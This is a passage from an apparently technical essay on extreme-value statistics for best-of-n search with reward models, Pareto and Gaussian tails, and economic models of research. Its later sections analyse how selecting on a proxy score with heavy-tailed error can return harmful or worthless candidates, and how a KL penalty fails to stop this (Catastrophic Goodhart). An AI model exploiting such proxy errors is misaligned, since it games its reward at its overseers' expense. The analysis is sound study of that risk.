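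These sample sizes assume that the generalized Pareto formula is exact above the threshold, which it isn't for Gaussian scores. Suppose we had an unlimited supply of scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fitted the formula to the top 10% by matching the mean and variance of the excesses. We would get ξ = −0.16 and forecast a characteristic value of 4.15 for a million candidates, when the true value is 4.75. The fitted distribution would have a ceiling at 4.67, which is also below the true value.

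Using only the top 1% gives ξ = −0.09 and a forecast of 4.62, which is much closer, but we would then need 40,000 scores to have 400 excesses. Belzile and Davison consider this slow convergence less worrying than it looks, because the fit only has to extrapolate well to the levels a user needs. Here the forecast from the top-10% fit is only 0.15 too low at 10,000 candidates.

### The Hill estimator

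If we know that the scores have a power-law tail, we can estimate α more precisely. For Pareto scores, the logarithm of the score divided by t, among scores above t, is exponential with mean 1/α. Bruce Hill proposed in 1975 to estimate that mean by the average over the k highest scores. Writing X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ … for the scores in descending order and using the next-highest score as the threshold, the estimate of ξ = 1/α is

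H = (1/k)·[log(X₁/X_(k+1)) + … + log(X_k/X_(k+1))].

Ishay Weissman's formula of 1978 then forecasts the larger search:

u(N) ≈ X_(k+1)·(kN/m)^H.

For large k, the standard error of the Hill estimator H is ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for the generalized Pareto fit. With α = 2, the Hill estimator's standard error is a third as large, so it needs only a ninth as many excesses for the same precision.

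The hard part is choosing k. For the estimate to converge to the right value, k must grow without limit while k/m shrinks to zero, according to *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017). A small k makes the estimate noisy, and a large k is likely to bias it. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) calls the choice of k a pervasive challenge in extreme value statistics.

Subtracting 1 from Pareto scores with α = 2, for example, makes the lowest score 0 and leaves the tail index at 2. The true characteristic value at a million candidates is then 999. The table shows the α that the Hill estimator would give with unlimited data, the estimator's random error with 10,000 scores, and the forecast based on that biased α.

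| Scores used | α with unlimited data | Standard error with 10,000 scores | Forecast u(1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.57 | about 3% | 3,390 |
| Top 1% | 1.87 | about 10% | 1,250 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.96 | about 32% | 1,040 |

Estimating α from the top 10% of scores would give a precise but biased result, and the forecast would be more than three times too high. Using only the top 0.1% would make the bias small but leave just ten scores to estimate from. In practice, analysts plot the estimate against k, the number of top scores used, and look for a range where it levels off.

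Adding 1 back to every score would remove the bias at every threshold, so the estimate depends on the scale's zero point. Zero has a clear meaning for crop yields but is usually arbitrary for reward-model ratings. This is a reason for caution about the results Hsu and colleagues get by applying the Hill estimator to the ratings of each prompt's answers.

The estimator also returns a positive ξ when the tail is not a power law. If we applied it to the top 10% of an unlimited supply of Gaussian scores, it would give α of about 3.4, and Weissman's formula would forecast 36 for a million candidates instead of 4.75. If we first added 10 to every score and subtracted 10 from the resulting forecast, we would get 8.0. Belzile and Davison's rainfall example has a milder form of this problem. The Weissman forecasts rise steadily as the fit includes more scores, while the generalized Pareto forecasts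 stay almost constant.

The Hill estimator can also err in the other direction when the tail is a real power law. Lévy-stable distributions are the possible limits of rescaled sums, and all except the Gaussian have α below 2 and infinite variance. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulates samples of 10,000 draws from them and finds that the Hill estimate is much too high when the true α is close to 2. An estimate above 2 therefore doesn't prove that the variance is finite.

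### Assuming that the tail is Gaussian

Assuming a more specific tail can also reduce the uncertainty. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) assumes that a reward model's ratings are exactly Gaussian above some threshold and can have any distribution below it. In the paper's experiments, the Gaussian part is the top 20% of ratings. The Gaussian's parameters μ and σ describe only this part, so they need not equal the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings.

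Their main evidence comes from two sets of 5,000 ratings. A small Llama model wrote two openings, each for an answer to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and completed each opening 5,000 times. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 rated the completions. Li and colleagues compared the ranked ratings with the values a Gaussian would predict at the same ranks, and measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match.

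| Ratings | R², Gaussian fitted to all ratings | R², Gaussian fitted to the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| First opening | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| Second opening | 0.971 | 0.999 |

They also plotted ratings for nine more openings. The bulk of the ratings was often skewed or had several peaks, while the top 20% looked Gaussian by eye. Yano and colleagues indirectly support this with their finding that best-of-n accuracy follows a formula based on Gaussian tails.

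The forecasting algorithm has four steps.

1. Take the top 10% of the m ratings. Using half of the assumed Gaussian part leaves a margin for error in locating its boundary.
2. Compute the mean and variance of these ratings.
3. Find the Gaussian whose own top 10% has that mean and variance. Its σ is 2.43 times the standard deviation of the top ratings, and its μ is their mean minus 1.755σ.
4. Forecast the average best of N as μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the average best of N Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

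For N = 1,000, the forecast is the mean of the top 10% plus 3.6 times their standard deviation. For N = 1,000,000, the multiple is 7.6, so an error in that standard deviation changes the forecast more in a larger search.

Li and colleagues prove that, if the tail assumption holds and m is large enough, the error exceeds

c·(√(log N·log(1/δ)/m) + (1 − p/2)^N)

with probability at most δ, where p is the Gaussian share of the ratings and c is a constant that depends on p and the rating distribution. The first term comes from errors in μ and σ, and it grows with √(log N) because E(N) multiplies the error in σ. The last term covers the possibility that all N ratings fall below the top p/2, where the distribution may not be Gaussian. With p = 0.2 and N = 100, it is only 0.00003.

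For fixed δ, the main error is therefore of order √(log N/m). Increasing N from a thousand candidates to a billion multiplies this error by only 1.7, and tripling the sample size offsets the increase. The standard error of a generalized Pareto forecast grows much faster, roughly like (log N)² when ξ = 0, because it involves estimating ξ from the data. The bound doesn't apply if the tail stops being Gaussian beyond the highest ratings in the sample.

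### How much a good fit at 5,000 draws settles

The characteristic value for 5,000 Gaussian scores is 3.54, so a sample of that size contains little information about scores above 4. An exponential tail would give an R² of about 0.98, so values of 0.996 and 0.999 are evidence against it. A bounded tail is harder to exclude. A generalized Pareto tail with ξ = −0.21 and a ceiling 4.03 standard deviations above μ can match the mean and variance of the Gaussian's top 20%, and it would give an R² of about 0.998.

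A small sample could also miss a rare group of high-variance answers. If one answer in 100,000 comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation 3, a sample of 5,000 has a 95% chance of containing none of them. The table compares the three tails, with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

| N | Gaussian | Bounded tail | Gaussian with a rare wide group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.09 | 2.99 | 3.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 3.79 | 4.90 |
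| 1,000,000,000 | 6.00 | 3.97 | 11.2 |

The choice makes little difference at a thousand candidates, the largest search Li and colleagues tested, but at a billion the forecasts range from about 4 to 11.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses a different tail for the same kind of ratings. It takes the exponential of each rating and fits a shifted exponential distribution to the values above the median. Under this model, the characteristic rating grows only like log log N for large N. Going from a thousand answers to a million raises it by at most 0.75 points, compared with 1.66 under a Gaussian tail with standard deviation 1.

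### A two-stage search based on the forecasts

In their method, Scaling-Law Guided search, Li and colleagues use their forecasts to decide which partial answer is worth completing many times, given a total budget of N completions.

1. The language model writes K openings, each 100 tokens (short pieces of text) long.
2. It completes each opening m times, and the reward model rates the results.
3. The forecasting algorithm estimates the average best of N completions for each opening.
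4. The remaining N − Km completions all go to the opening with the highest forecast.
5. The search returns the highest-rated answer from either stage.

For N = 1,000, their schedule sets K = 8 and m = 65. When K is no larger than m, which is true for every budget in their schedule, they first complete m openings once each and keep the K with the best ratings. Part of the gain may therefore come from this initial screening.

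A Gaussian model shows why searching in two stages can help. Suppose the average rating varies between openings with standard deviation σ₀, and completions of one opening vary around its average with standard deviation σ₁. Best-of-n search needs a good opening and a good completion in the same draw, so its best rating grows like √(σ₀² + σ₁²)·√(2 log N). Choosing a good opening first and then a good completion gives growth like (σ₀ + σ₁)·√(2 log N). When σ₀ = σ₁, the two-stage multiplier is 41% larger.

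Li and colleagues prove that, for large enough N, the two-stage search in this model does at least as well as best-of-n with N^(1+γ) candidates. With t = σ₁/σ₀, the exponent is

γ = √2·t/(4(t + 1)√(1 + t²)).

For t = 1 this is 1/8, so a budget of 1,000 would match a best-of-n search with n of about 2,400, if 1,000 is large enough. The advantage disappears if either source of variation is removed.

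They report that the two-stage search beat best-of-n at every budget on three sets of competition problems. They scored each method by adding up the highest reward-model rating for each problem in a set, not by counting the problems solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024 with N = 1,000, the search scored 120.2 against 92.9 for best-of-n with the small Llama model, and 256.0 against 247.1 with a larger Qwen model. The gains are about 0.9 and 0.3 rating points per problem.

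The paper's claims about saving compute conflict with these figures. It says the Qwen model scored 338.1 on AIME 2024 using the two-stage search with 500 completions, about the same as the 337.9 for best-of-n with 1,000. But it also gives that best-of-n score as 247.1. For the Llama model, it reports 133.9 for the two-stage search at N = 500 and 119.8 for best-of-n at N = 700, both higher than the model's AIME 2024 scores for the same methods at N = 1,000. In a separate test on AIME 2024, the two-stage search scored only 91.2 at N = 500. The higher figures may belong to one of the other problem sets. The paper's tables cover goodness of fit and search settings but not scores, so they can't resolve the conflict, and the claim that the method halves the budget on AIME 2024 is unsupported.

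That separate test also compared choosing an opening by forecast with choosing by average rating. At N = 500 with the Llama model, choosing by forecast scored 91.2 and choosing by average scored 61.5, so the high ratings were a better guide than the average. This doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate. The schedule for that budget allows 50 completions per opening, so each forecast would rest on about five ratings, far fewer than the 20 or so excesses Belzile and Davison recommend.

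## What extra search effort buys

We can measure the gain from a larger search by how much the best score rises when n doubles. For Gaussian scores, doubling n adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to log n. Since √(2 log n) rises by about 1/√(2 log n) for each unit of log n, the best score rises by about 0.69σ/√(2 log n). The table gives the exact gain in the average best score for four distributions.

| Scores | Effect of doubling n | From 10 | From 1,000 | From 1,000,000 |
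|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | adds about 0.69/√(2 log n) | +0.33 | +0.19 | +0.14 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | adds about 0.69 | +0.67 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | multiplies the best by 2^(1/α), here 1.41 | +2.30 | +23.2 | +734 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | halves the gap to the ceiling | +0.043 | +0.0005 | +0.0000005 |

Each doubling of n takes as many new draws as the whole search before it, so the gain per draw shrinks even for exponential scores, where each doubling raises the best score by a constant amount. It also shrinks for Pareto scores with α = 2, where four times as many draws only double the best score.

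We can also find the value of a single extra draw. The nth draw improves the search only if it is the best of all n, which has probability 1/n. If it is, it beats the previous best by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. The size of that gap doesn't depend on the order of the draws, so on average the nth draw adds

(average gap between best and second best)/n.

Based on the gaps given earlier, the thousandth draw raises the expected best score by 0.00029 for Gaussian scores, 0.001 for exponential scores and 0.028 for Pareto scores with α = 2.

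### Draws needed to reach a given score

The characteristic value reaches a score x when n is 1/(1 − F(x)). For Gaussian scores, reaching 3σ takes 741 draws and reaching 6σ takes about a billion. The next table shows how many times more draws it takes to get from one score to another.

| Scores | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 43 | 110 | 290 | 1.4 million |
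| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 20 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4 |

If a Gaussian search takes a minute to reach 3σ, it takes 43 minutes to reach 4σ, a little over three days to reach 5σ and 2.6 years to reach 6σ. A Pareto search with α = 2 that reaches 3 in a minute reaches 6 in four minutes. For a power law with exponent α, multiplying the target by r multiplies the number of draws needed by r^α, whatever the starting point.

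### A price for each draw

Suppose each draw subtracts c from the searcher's final score. The search should continue as long as the next draw raises the best score found by more than c on average. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) applies this rule to job interviews, to animals choosing mates and to foragers who face more danger the longer they look for larger fruit. If even a second draw would add less than c on average, the searcher should take one candidate at random without measuring it. For Gaussian scores, this is the case when c is above 0.56σ.

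With c = 0.001 and exponential scores with mean 1, the nth draw adds 1/n, so the search stops at 1,000 draws. For Gaussian scores, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) differentiates σ√(2 log n) to approximate the value of another draw, which gives

σ/(n√(2 log n)).

Setting this equal to 0.001 with σ = 1 gives 296 draws. The exact averages put the best n at about 320.

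For Pareto scores with α above 1, the average best is close to Γ(1 − 1/α)·n^(1/α). Its slope equals c at

n = (Γ(1 − 1/α)/(αc))^(α/(α−1)).

With a tail index of α = 2 and a deduction of c = 0.001 from the score per draw, the average net score is highest at about 785,000 draws. At the optimal n, the deductions total 1/α of the average best score, which is half when α = 2.

The table compares the four distributions at c = 0.001. The last column is for a searcher who draws one candidate at a time and can stop at any point.

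| Scores | Best fixed n | Average best | Total price | Average net of price | Net when drawing one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 31 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.938 | 0.955 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | about 320 | 2.90 | 0.32 | 2.58 | 2.72 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.00 | 6.49 | 6.91 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 785,000 | 1,571 | 785 | 785 | 1,000 |

A searcher drawing from a Gaussian doesn't need to find the best n exactly, because stopping at 200 or 500 draws would lose less than 0.05. Choosing n is harder with a Pareto distribution because the best n depends heavily on α. It is about 9,600 for α = 3 and 5.7 billion for α = 1.5, and an estimate of α from a small sample could easily be off by 1.5.

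With α = 2, the Pareto search also has a 28% chance of finding a best score worth less than its 785,000 draws cost. That number of draws maximises the average best score net of cost. Maximising the median instead takes about 361,000 draws.

The effect of lowering c also differs greatly between distributions. If c falls tenfold, to 0.0001, the best n rises to 99 for uniform scores, about 2,700 for Gaussian scores, 10,000 for exponential scores and 78.5 million for Pareto scores.

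### Stopping when a score is good enough

A searcher who sees each score before deciding whether to draw again can do better than one who fixes n in advance. If the distribution is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score above a fixed threshold t. The threshold is the score at which one more draw would improve the best by c on average, where c is the amount deducted from the final score for each draw. That average improvement is the area under the survival function beyond t. For exponential scores with mean 1, the area is e^(−t), so t is 6.91 when c = 0.001.

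The threshold also equals the searcher's average final score minus the total price of the draws, which gives the last column of the table. For Gaussian scores, the search stops at the first score above 2.72 and takes about 305 draws on average. That average is close to the best fixed n, but the searcher doesn't make hundreds of extra draws after an early success.

Jacobson and colleagues connect this rule to Pandora's Box, a search problem that Martin Weitzman studied in 1979. They point out that drawing one at a time saves computation but wastes time, because a server with enough capacity can write many answers at once. Their own method uses at most two batches:

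1. Draw a first batch of answers, and record the best rating and how long the batch took.
2. Predict the improvement from a second batch and how long it would take.
3. Draw the second batch only if the improvement is worth more than the answers and the waiting together.

Since they replace each rating by its rank u, between 0 and 1, the average improvement from N more answers has an exact formula:

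(1 − u) − (1 − u^(N+1))/(N + 1).

If the best answer so far has rank 0.95, another 16 answers would raise it by 0.016 on average. At 0.00032 per answer, the price used in one simulation, the batch costs 0.005, so it is worth drawing if waiting costs less than about 0.011. At rank 0.99, the average improvement is only 0.0008, which is less than the batch costs, so the search should stop.

In simulations, the method matched the ratings of ordinary best-of-n at a lower combined cost. Predicting the second batch's speed from the first's helped most when speed varied a lot. The delays were simulated, so the test doesn't show how large the saving would be on a busy server.

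### More draws or better draws

A searcher can also spend money on a better source of candidates. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* compares sources of Gaussian scores that charge different prices. With a budget B, a source with mean μ, standard deviation σ and price c gives B/c draws, so its average best is about

μ + σ√(2 log(B/c)).

Suppose a draw from source A takes 1 unit of effort and a draw from source B takes 10. Both sources are normal with standard deviation 1, but A has mean 0 and B has mean 0.5. With 1,000 units of effort, the best draw averages 3.24 from A and 3.01 from B. With a million units, B is slightly ahead, at 4.88 against 4.86. B's higher mean always adds 0.5, while the loss from having a tenth as many draws shrinks as total effort grows.

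As n grows, it takes a larger multiple of draws to match the gain from a wider spread. Raising σ by 10% raises the average best of a mean-zero source by 10%. Matching that gain with more draws alone takes 3.2 times as many when n is a thousand, and about 13 times as many when n is a million.

### Research as search: Kortum's argument

Economists have used the same growth laws to ask how fast research effort must grow to keep productivity rising by a steady percentage each year. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) treats research as draws from a distribution of production techniques, with each industry using the best technique found so far.

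Kortum wanted to explain why research employment and productivity had both risen for decades while patenting stayed roughly constant. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version of the paper, gives the full argument.

1. An idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The nth idea does so with probability 1/n, whatever the distribution.
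2. The rate of patenting is therefore the number of new ideas per year divided by the total number so far. If both grow at the same steady rate, patenting is constant.
3. If constant patenting is to raise productivity by a steady percentage, a new patent must improve on the old technique by the same percentage on average, however advanced that technique is. Kortum requires the whole distribution of percentage improvements to stay the same.
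4. Write S for the survival function and set the lowest productivity to 1. Among ideas that beat productivity x, the share that beat it by a factor of at least y is S(xy)/S(x). If this doesn't depend on x, it must equal S(y), so S(xy) = S(x)·S(y). The only survival functions that satisfy this are powers, S(x) = x^(−α).

The draws must therefore come from a Pareto distribution. *Innovation as a search process*, a set of notes on the model, shows that the average improvement is then 1/(α − 1), or 100% for α = 2 and 25% for α = 5.

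The best of n draws grows like n^(1/α), so productivity grows at 1/α times the growth rate of n, the total number of draws. If n grows by 4% a year and α is 2, productivity grows by 2% a year. If the number of researchers is constant, n grows by a smaller percentage each year and productivity growth falls towards zero. In the model, the number of researchers keeps rising because the population grows.

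The notes also describe how a constant number of researchers can produce steady growth if each discovery raises the lowest productivity of future draws, so that researchers stop looking at obsolete ideas. The score distribution then improves over time, so the growth laws for a fixed distribution no longer apply.

Kortum reports that statistical estimates of 1/α were generally below 0.1, which implies an α above 10. At such values, research would explain only 10% to 20% of observed productivity growth. The model therefore explains the pattern of growth more easily than its size.

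### Jones's argument: many more draws from a thin tail

Jones asks whether steady growth really requires a Pareto tail. His starting point is the theorem described earlier, by which the share of the distribution above the best shrinks like 1/n for any continuous distribution. If the number of draws rises by 1%, the survival function at the best score must therefore fall by about 1%. How far the score has to rise for that depends on the tail's elasticity, η(x), which is the percentage by which the survival function falls when x rises by 1%. So, approximately,

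growth rate of the best score = (growth rate of n)/η(best score).

For a Pareto distribution, η is always α, which gives Kortum's result. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, η(x) = x, so the same percentage increase in draws produces a smaller percentage gain as the best score rises. If n grows exponentially, the best score grows only linearly.

Jones restores steady growth by making n grow faster. If researchers have k ingredients and each can be in or out of a recipe, there are n = 2^k possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes and forty give about a trillion. If scores are exponential, the best one grows in proportion to log n, which is k·log 2, so productivity grows by 2% a year if k does. If scores are Gaussian, the best one grows like √k, and the same growth in k raises productivity by 1% a year.

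His second theorem covers unbounded distributions. When k grows at a steady rate g, the best score settles into steady exponential growth if and only if η(x)/x^p tends to a positive constant for some positive p. The best score's growth rate is then g/p.

The formula above shows why. The growth rate of n is now k·g·log 2, which itself grows exponentially because k does. For the best score to grow exponentially at a constant rate, η must grow in proportion to k, so η must be a power of the score. For a tail like exp(−x^p), that power is p, which is 1 for the exponential distribution and 2 for the Gaussian.

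This condition excludes many distributions with a Gumbel limit. For lognormal scores, the growth rate keeps rising because the best score grows like e raised to a multiple of √k. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, has survival function exp(−(e^(βx) − 1)), and the best score from it grows only like log k. At the other extreme, log-Pareto scores with α = 1 could give exponential growth from a constant number of draws each year. Jones treats that case as an illustration, since it implies far more inequality in productivity between firms than we observe.

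### Can patents tell the two models apart?

The models predict different patent flows under steady growth. With a Pareto tail, each improvement is large, so a constant flow of improvements is enough to sustain growth. With an exponential tail, the average improvement is a fixed amount and therefore a shrinking percentage of productivity, so steady growth requires more improvements every year.

Jones reports that the American patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019, including 186,000 of American origin. He argues that if Kortum's model were right, the increase in patents should have raised economic growth about eightfold, which it didn't. Patents also rose in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, and academic publications have grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970.

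The evidence favours Jones, though not decisively. Legal changes since 1980 may have made patents easier to get, so a patent may not measure the same thing in both periods. A count of breakthrough patents, identified by the novelty and influence of their text, should be less affected. It rose more than twentyfold over the century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Jones also counts foreign inventions, because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses. Kortum left them out because they mostly come from research done elsewhere.

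A more basic objection is that nobody can evaluate 2^k recipes. With 100 ingredients there are about 10^30 recipes, and each additional ingredient doubles that number. Jones replies that researchers can discard bad combinations almost at once, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves. In the simplest version of his model, the number of record-breaking ideas per researcher stays constant. But discarding recipes that quickly requires some knowledge of which ones are likely to be good, and the model doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from.

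Thin tails also make the best and second-best techniques almost equally productive in percentage terms. If a firm's profit margin depends on its lead over the next-best firm, both margins and the incentive to do research shrink towards zero. Jones acknowledges this and concludes that his approach needs a different theory of profit margins.

### Selecting part by part

Jones gets growth from a light tail by assuming an enormous number of draws. When a candidate consists of separate parts, choosing each part separately can achieve a similar gain with very few draws.

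*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a sequence of m independent parts, each with a score between 0 and 1. The score of the whole sequence is the average over its parts, and μ is the average score of a single part. A long sequence rarely scores far from μ, because good and bad parts balance out. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, one sequence scores μ + ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²). The chance that at least one of n sequences does so is then at most n times as large, so a likely success takes at least roughly

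e^(2mε²)

draws. For a gain of ε = 0.1, this is 7 draws for 100 parts, 22,000 for 500 parts and 485 million for 1,000 parts.

The growth law for Gaussian scores gives the same answer. If each part is equally likely to score 0 or 1, the average of m parts is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/(2√m). The best of n sequences then beats the mean by about √((log n)/(2m)), and setting this equal to ε gives n = e^(2mε²). As usual, the simple formula underestimates the n required. For 1,000 parts and a target average of 0.6, it gives about 490 million sequences, but only about one sequence in 7 billion reaches that average.

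Now suppose we draw each part n times and keep the best version before moving on. If parts score 0 or 1, the chance that the chosen version scores 1 is

1 − (1 − μ)^n.

With μ = 0.5, keeping the best of two versions of each part raises the average from 0.5 to 0.75, and keeping the best of ten raises it to 0.999. The number of versions needed per part doesn't depend on m. For 1,000 parts, two versions of each takes 2,000 parts in total, while searching among whole sequences takes about 7 trillion to reach only 0.6.

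Between the two extremes, we can split the sequence into b equal blocks and choose the best of n versions of each. We write as much text as for n whole sequences, but for large n the gain is about √b times as large. With two blocks, the gain is 41% larger than for whole sequences, the same advantage as in the Gaussian model of two-stage search. With 1,000 parts in ten blocks, a gain of 0.1 takes about 27 versions of each block.

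The result depends on being able to judge part of an answer before the rest is written. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* acknowledges that a language model's words are not independent and that an answer's score is almost certainly not a sum over its words. A promising first step in a proof may lead nowhere, and choosing the best-looking step each time would then discard first steps that lead to a correct proof. Some reward models rate each step of a solution, which makes it possible to select step by step. Rating every word would also take many more calls to the reward model, and these can use more compute than the search saves.

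## What the growth laws imply when the score is a proxy

The gains so far have all been in the score. When the score is a proxy, a searcher also needs to know what happens to the true goal. The best Gaussian score grows slowly, which seems somewhat reassuring because it suggests that a modest search never gets far from ordinary options.

### The limited-search argument

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

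1. The search draws n candidates from a source whose typical candidates are harmless.
2. Scores have a light tail, so the best of n grows only like √(log n).
3. At any realistic n, the winner therefore scores only a few standard deviations above the mean.
4. Candidates that score this high are still much like ordinary ones. The harmful candidates, which exploit errors in the proxy, score far higher.
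5. The search therefore returns something harmless.

We can test the second and third steps by calculating how many draws it takes to reach a given score. The table gives the n at which the characteristic value reaches 3, 6 and 12 standard deviations above the mean.

| Height above the mean | Gaussian | Exponential | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 741 | 55 | 144 |
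| 6 standard deviations | 1.0 billion | 1,097 | 1,052 |
| 12 standard deviations | 6 × 10^32 | 442,000 | 8,200 |

The best of a thousand candidates has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching six standard deviations if the scores are Gaussian, and a 61% chance if they follow the t distribution. A small sample is rarely enough to tell the two distributions apart, and it may contain no candidates from a rare wide group like the one in the earlier mixture example.

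The exponential column is also a problem for the argument, because exponential scores have a light tail, yet the best of a thousand draws is about as high as with the t distribution. The best exponential score grows like log n, so "light tail" is too weak an assumption for the second step. The argument needs a tail about as thin as the Gaussian's, out to the scores the search will reach.

### How high the score gets and how common harm is

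Even with a Gaussian tail, the fourth step doesn't follow from the others. It assumes that harmful candidates have extraordinary scores, and no growth law supports that.

Suppose one draw in 10,000 is harmful and the proxy gives these draws the highest scores. If the scores are Gaussian, the harmful draws start at 3.7 standard deviations, which doesn't look alarming. A search over a thousand candidates will include at least one of them about 10% of the time, and will return one whenever it does. If the scores followed the t distribution instead, the harmful draws would start at 12.8 standard deviations, but the search would return one exactly as often.

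The argument conflates how high the best score gets, which depends on the tail, with whether the search draws a harmful candidate, which depends only on how common such candidates are. The winner of a thousand draws comes from roughly the top thousandth of the distribution under every tail, whether its score is 3.1 or 5.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a low score does not make it ordinary.

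The confusion can also make a search look worse than it is, because a score twelve standard deviations above the mean may belong to a good answer on a scale that stretches high values.

### A bound on expected harm

What survives of the limited-search argument is the n-fold bound, which applies to expected harm as well as to probabilities. Give every candidate a harm of zero or more. The harm done by the winner can't exceed the total harm of all n candidates, so

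expected harm of the winner ≤ n × average harm of a single draw.

This holds for any score and any tail. It doesn't require independence, because adding the averages of the terms gives the average of their total.

Suppose one answer in a million contains an error that costs $1 million to fix. The average cost is $1 for a single draw and at most $1,000 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 draws. A score that ranks the answers with the error first comes very close to that limit. The average cost stays at $1 if the score is unrelated to the error, and falls to practically zero if the score ranks those answers last. The bound is useless if the average harm of a single draw is infinite, as it is for power-law harms with α of 1 or less.

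The bound covers one search, but most systems run many. A thousand searches of a thousand candidates each make a million draws in total, so there is a 63% chance that at least one search draws the one-in-a-million answer.

To use the bound, a tester also has to know how common harmful draws are. The bound puts the risk from the best of 1,000 draws below 1% only if fewer than one draw in 100,000 is harmful. To be 95% confident of that, the tester has to inspect about 300,000 draws and find none harmful. Finding none in 3,000 draws shows, with the same confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which leaves the bound at 100%.

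### When a high score means a high goal

If the goal rises whenever the score rises, the candidate with the best score is also the best by the goal. The growth law for the goal then follows by changing the scale. Real proxies contain errors, and the simplest model of them is

score = goal + error.

Suppose the score is the sum of the goal and an error, which are independent and Gaussian, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score has a correlation of 0.71 with the goal, and on average half of a high score comes from the goal. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates averages 4.58 on the score and 2.29 on the goal. Ranking the same candidates by the goal itself would raise the goal average to 3.24. Ranking by the score takes about 250,000 candidates to reach that average.

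So about one draw in 90 has a higher goal value than a candidate from the top thousandth by score. The search keeps finding better candidates, but more slowly than the scores suggest.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The outcome can be very different when the error isn't Gaussian. Consider all candidates with some high score s. Those with goal v must have an error of s − v, so each goal value gets a weight proportional to how common that error is. If the error's density falls by a factor of e^r per unit near s, a goal of v gains a factor of about e^(rv) relative to a goal of 0. The effect of selection therefore depends on r:

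- For a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, r is s/σ². It grows with s, so higher scores keep favouring higher goals.
- For an exponential error with mean μ, r is 1/μ at every score, and the benefit levels off.
- For a power-law error, r is about (α + 1)/s. It shrinks to zero, and in the end selection has no effect on the goal.

The next table shows the winner's average goal value over many searches, when the goal is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Both error distributions have a standard deviation of √3, so the score has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal in both columns.

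| n | Average goal, Gaussian error | Average goal, error from Student t with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.035 |

At ten candidates, the winner's average goal value is slightly higher with the heavy-tailed error than with the other. With the heavy-tailed error, that average peaks at about 0.87 near 20 candidates, then falls back towards zero, the average for a single draw. The winning score keeps rising, and in a large search nearly all of it is error.

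In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both results when the error is independent of the goal. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Kwa et al. model selection as keeping every candidate that scores above a threshold, then raising the threshold. In a search, raising the threshold is much like increasing n.

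If the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed) and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the selected candidate's average goal value falls back toward that of a single draw as n grows. If the goal has no upper limit and the error's survival function falls faster than every exponential, that average grows without limit. Gaussian error meets this last condition, but exponential error doesn't.

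El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out a case where the goal is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the score threshold is above 1, raising it further doesn't change the average goal among the candidates that pass. That average is 0.58 if the error has mean 1 and 0.90 if it has mean 0.1.

Kwa and colleagues are mainly concerned with training, where developers often penalise a model for its relative entropy from the original. They show that this penalty gives little protection when scores have a heavy tail. With Pareto scores at α = 2, one draw in 10^12 exceeds a million. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 increases the average score from 2 to 22, with a relative entropy of only about 0.00015 nats. Best-of-2 has a relative entropy of 0.19 nats and raises the average to just 2.67. If the enormous scores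 are all error, the higher average brings no progress toward the goal. Best-of-n can't produce this shift at small n, because it makes any score at most n times as likely, and the shift makes the enormous scores ten million times as likely.

Kwa and colleagues investigated whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors by examining their ratings, since nobody can observe the errors directly. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha rated 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and the ratings looked roughly Gaussian. Its ratings of 30,000 random strings were more ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high ratings. Using the highest-rated one in 1% of answers would raise the average rating by only about 0.02 and would require 13 nats.

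This is decent evidence against a very heavy tail in that model's ratings. But 16,000 draws typically reach only 3.8 standard deviations on a Gaussian scale, and the ratings combine goal and error. Kwa and colleagues also note that more selection should be harmless if errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that quality eventually falls as selection by a reward model gets stronger. Kwa and colleagues suggest this happens because the errors depend on the goal.

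### Errors that depend on the goal

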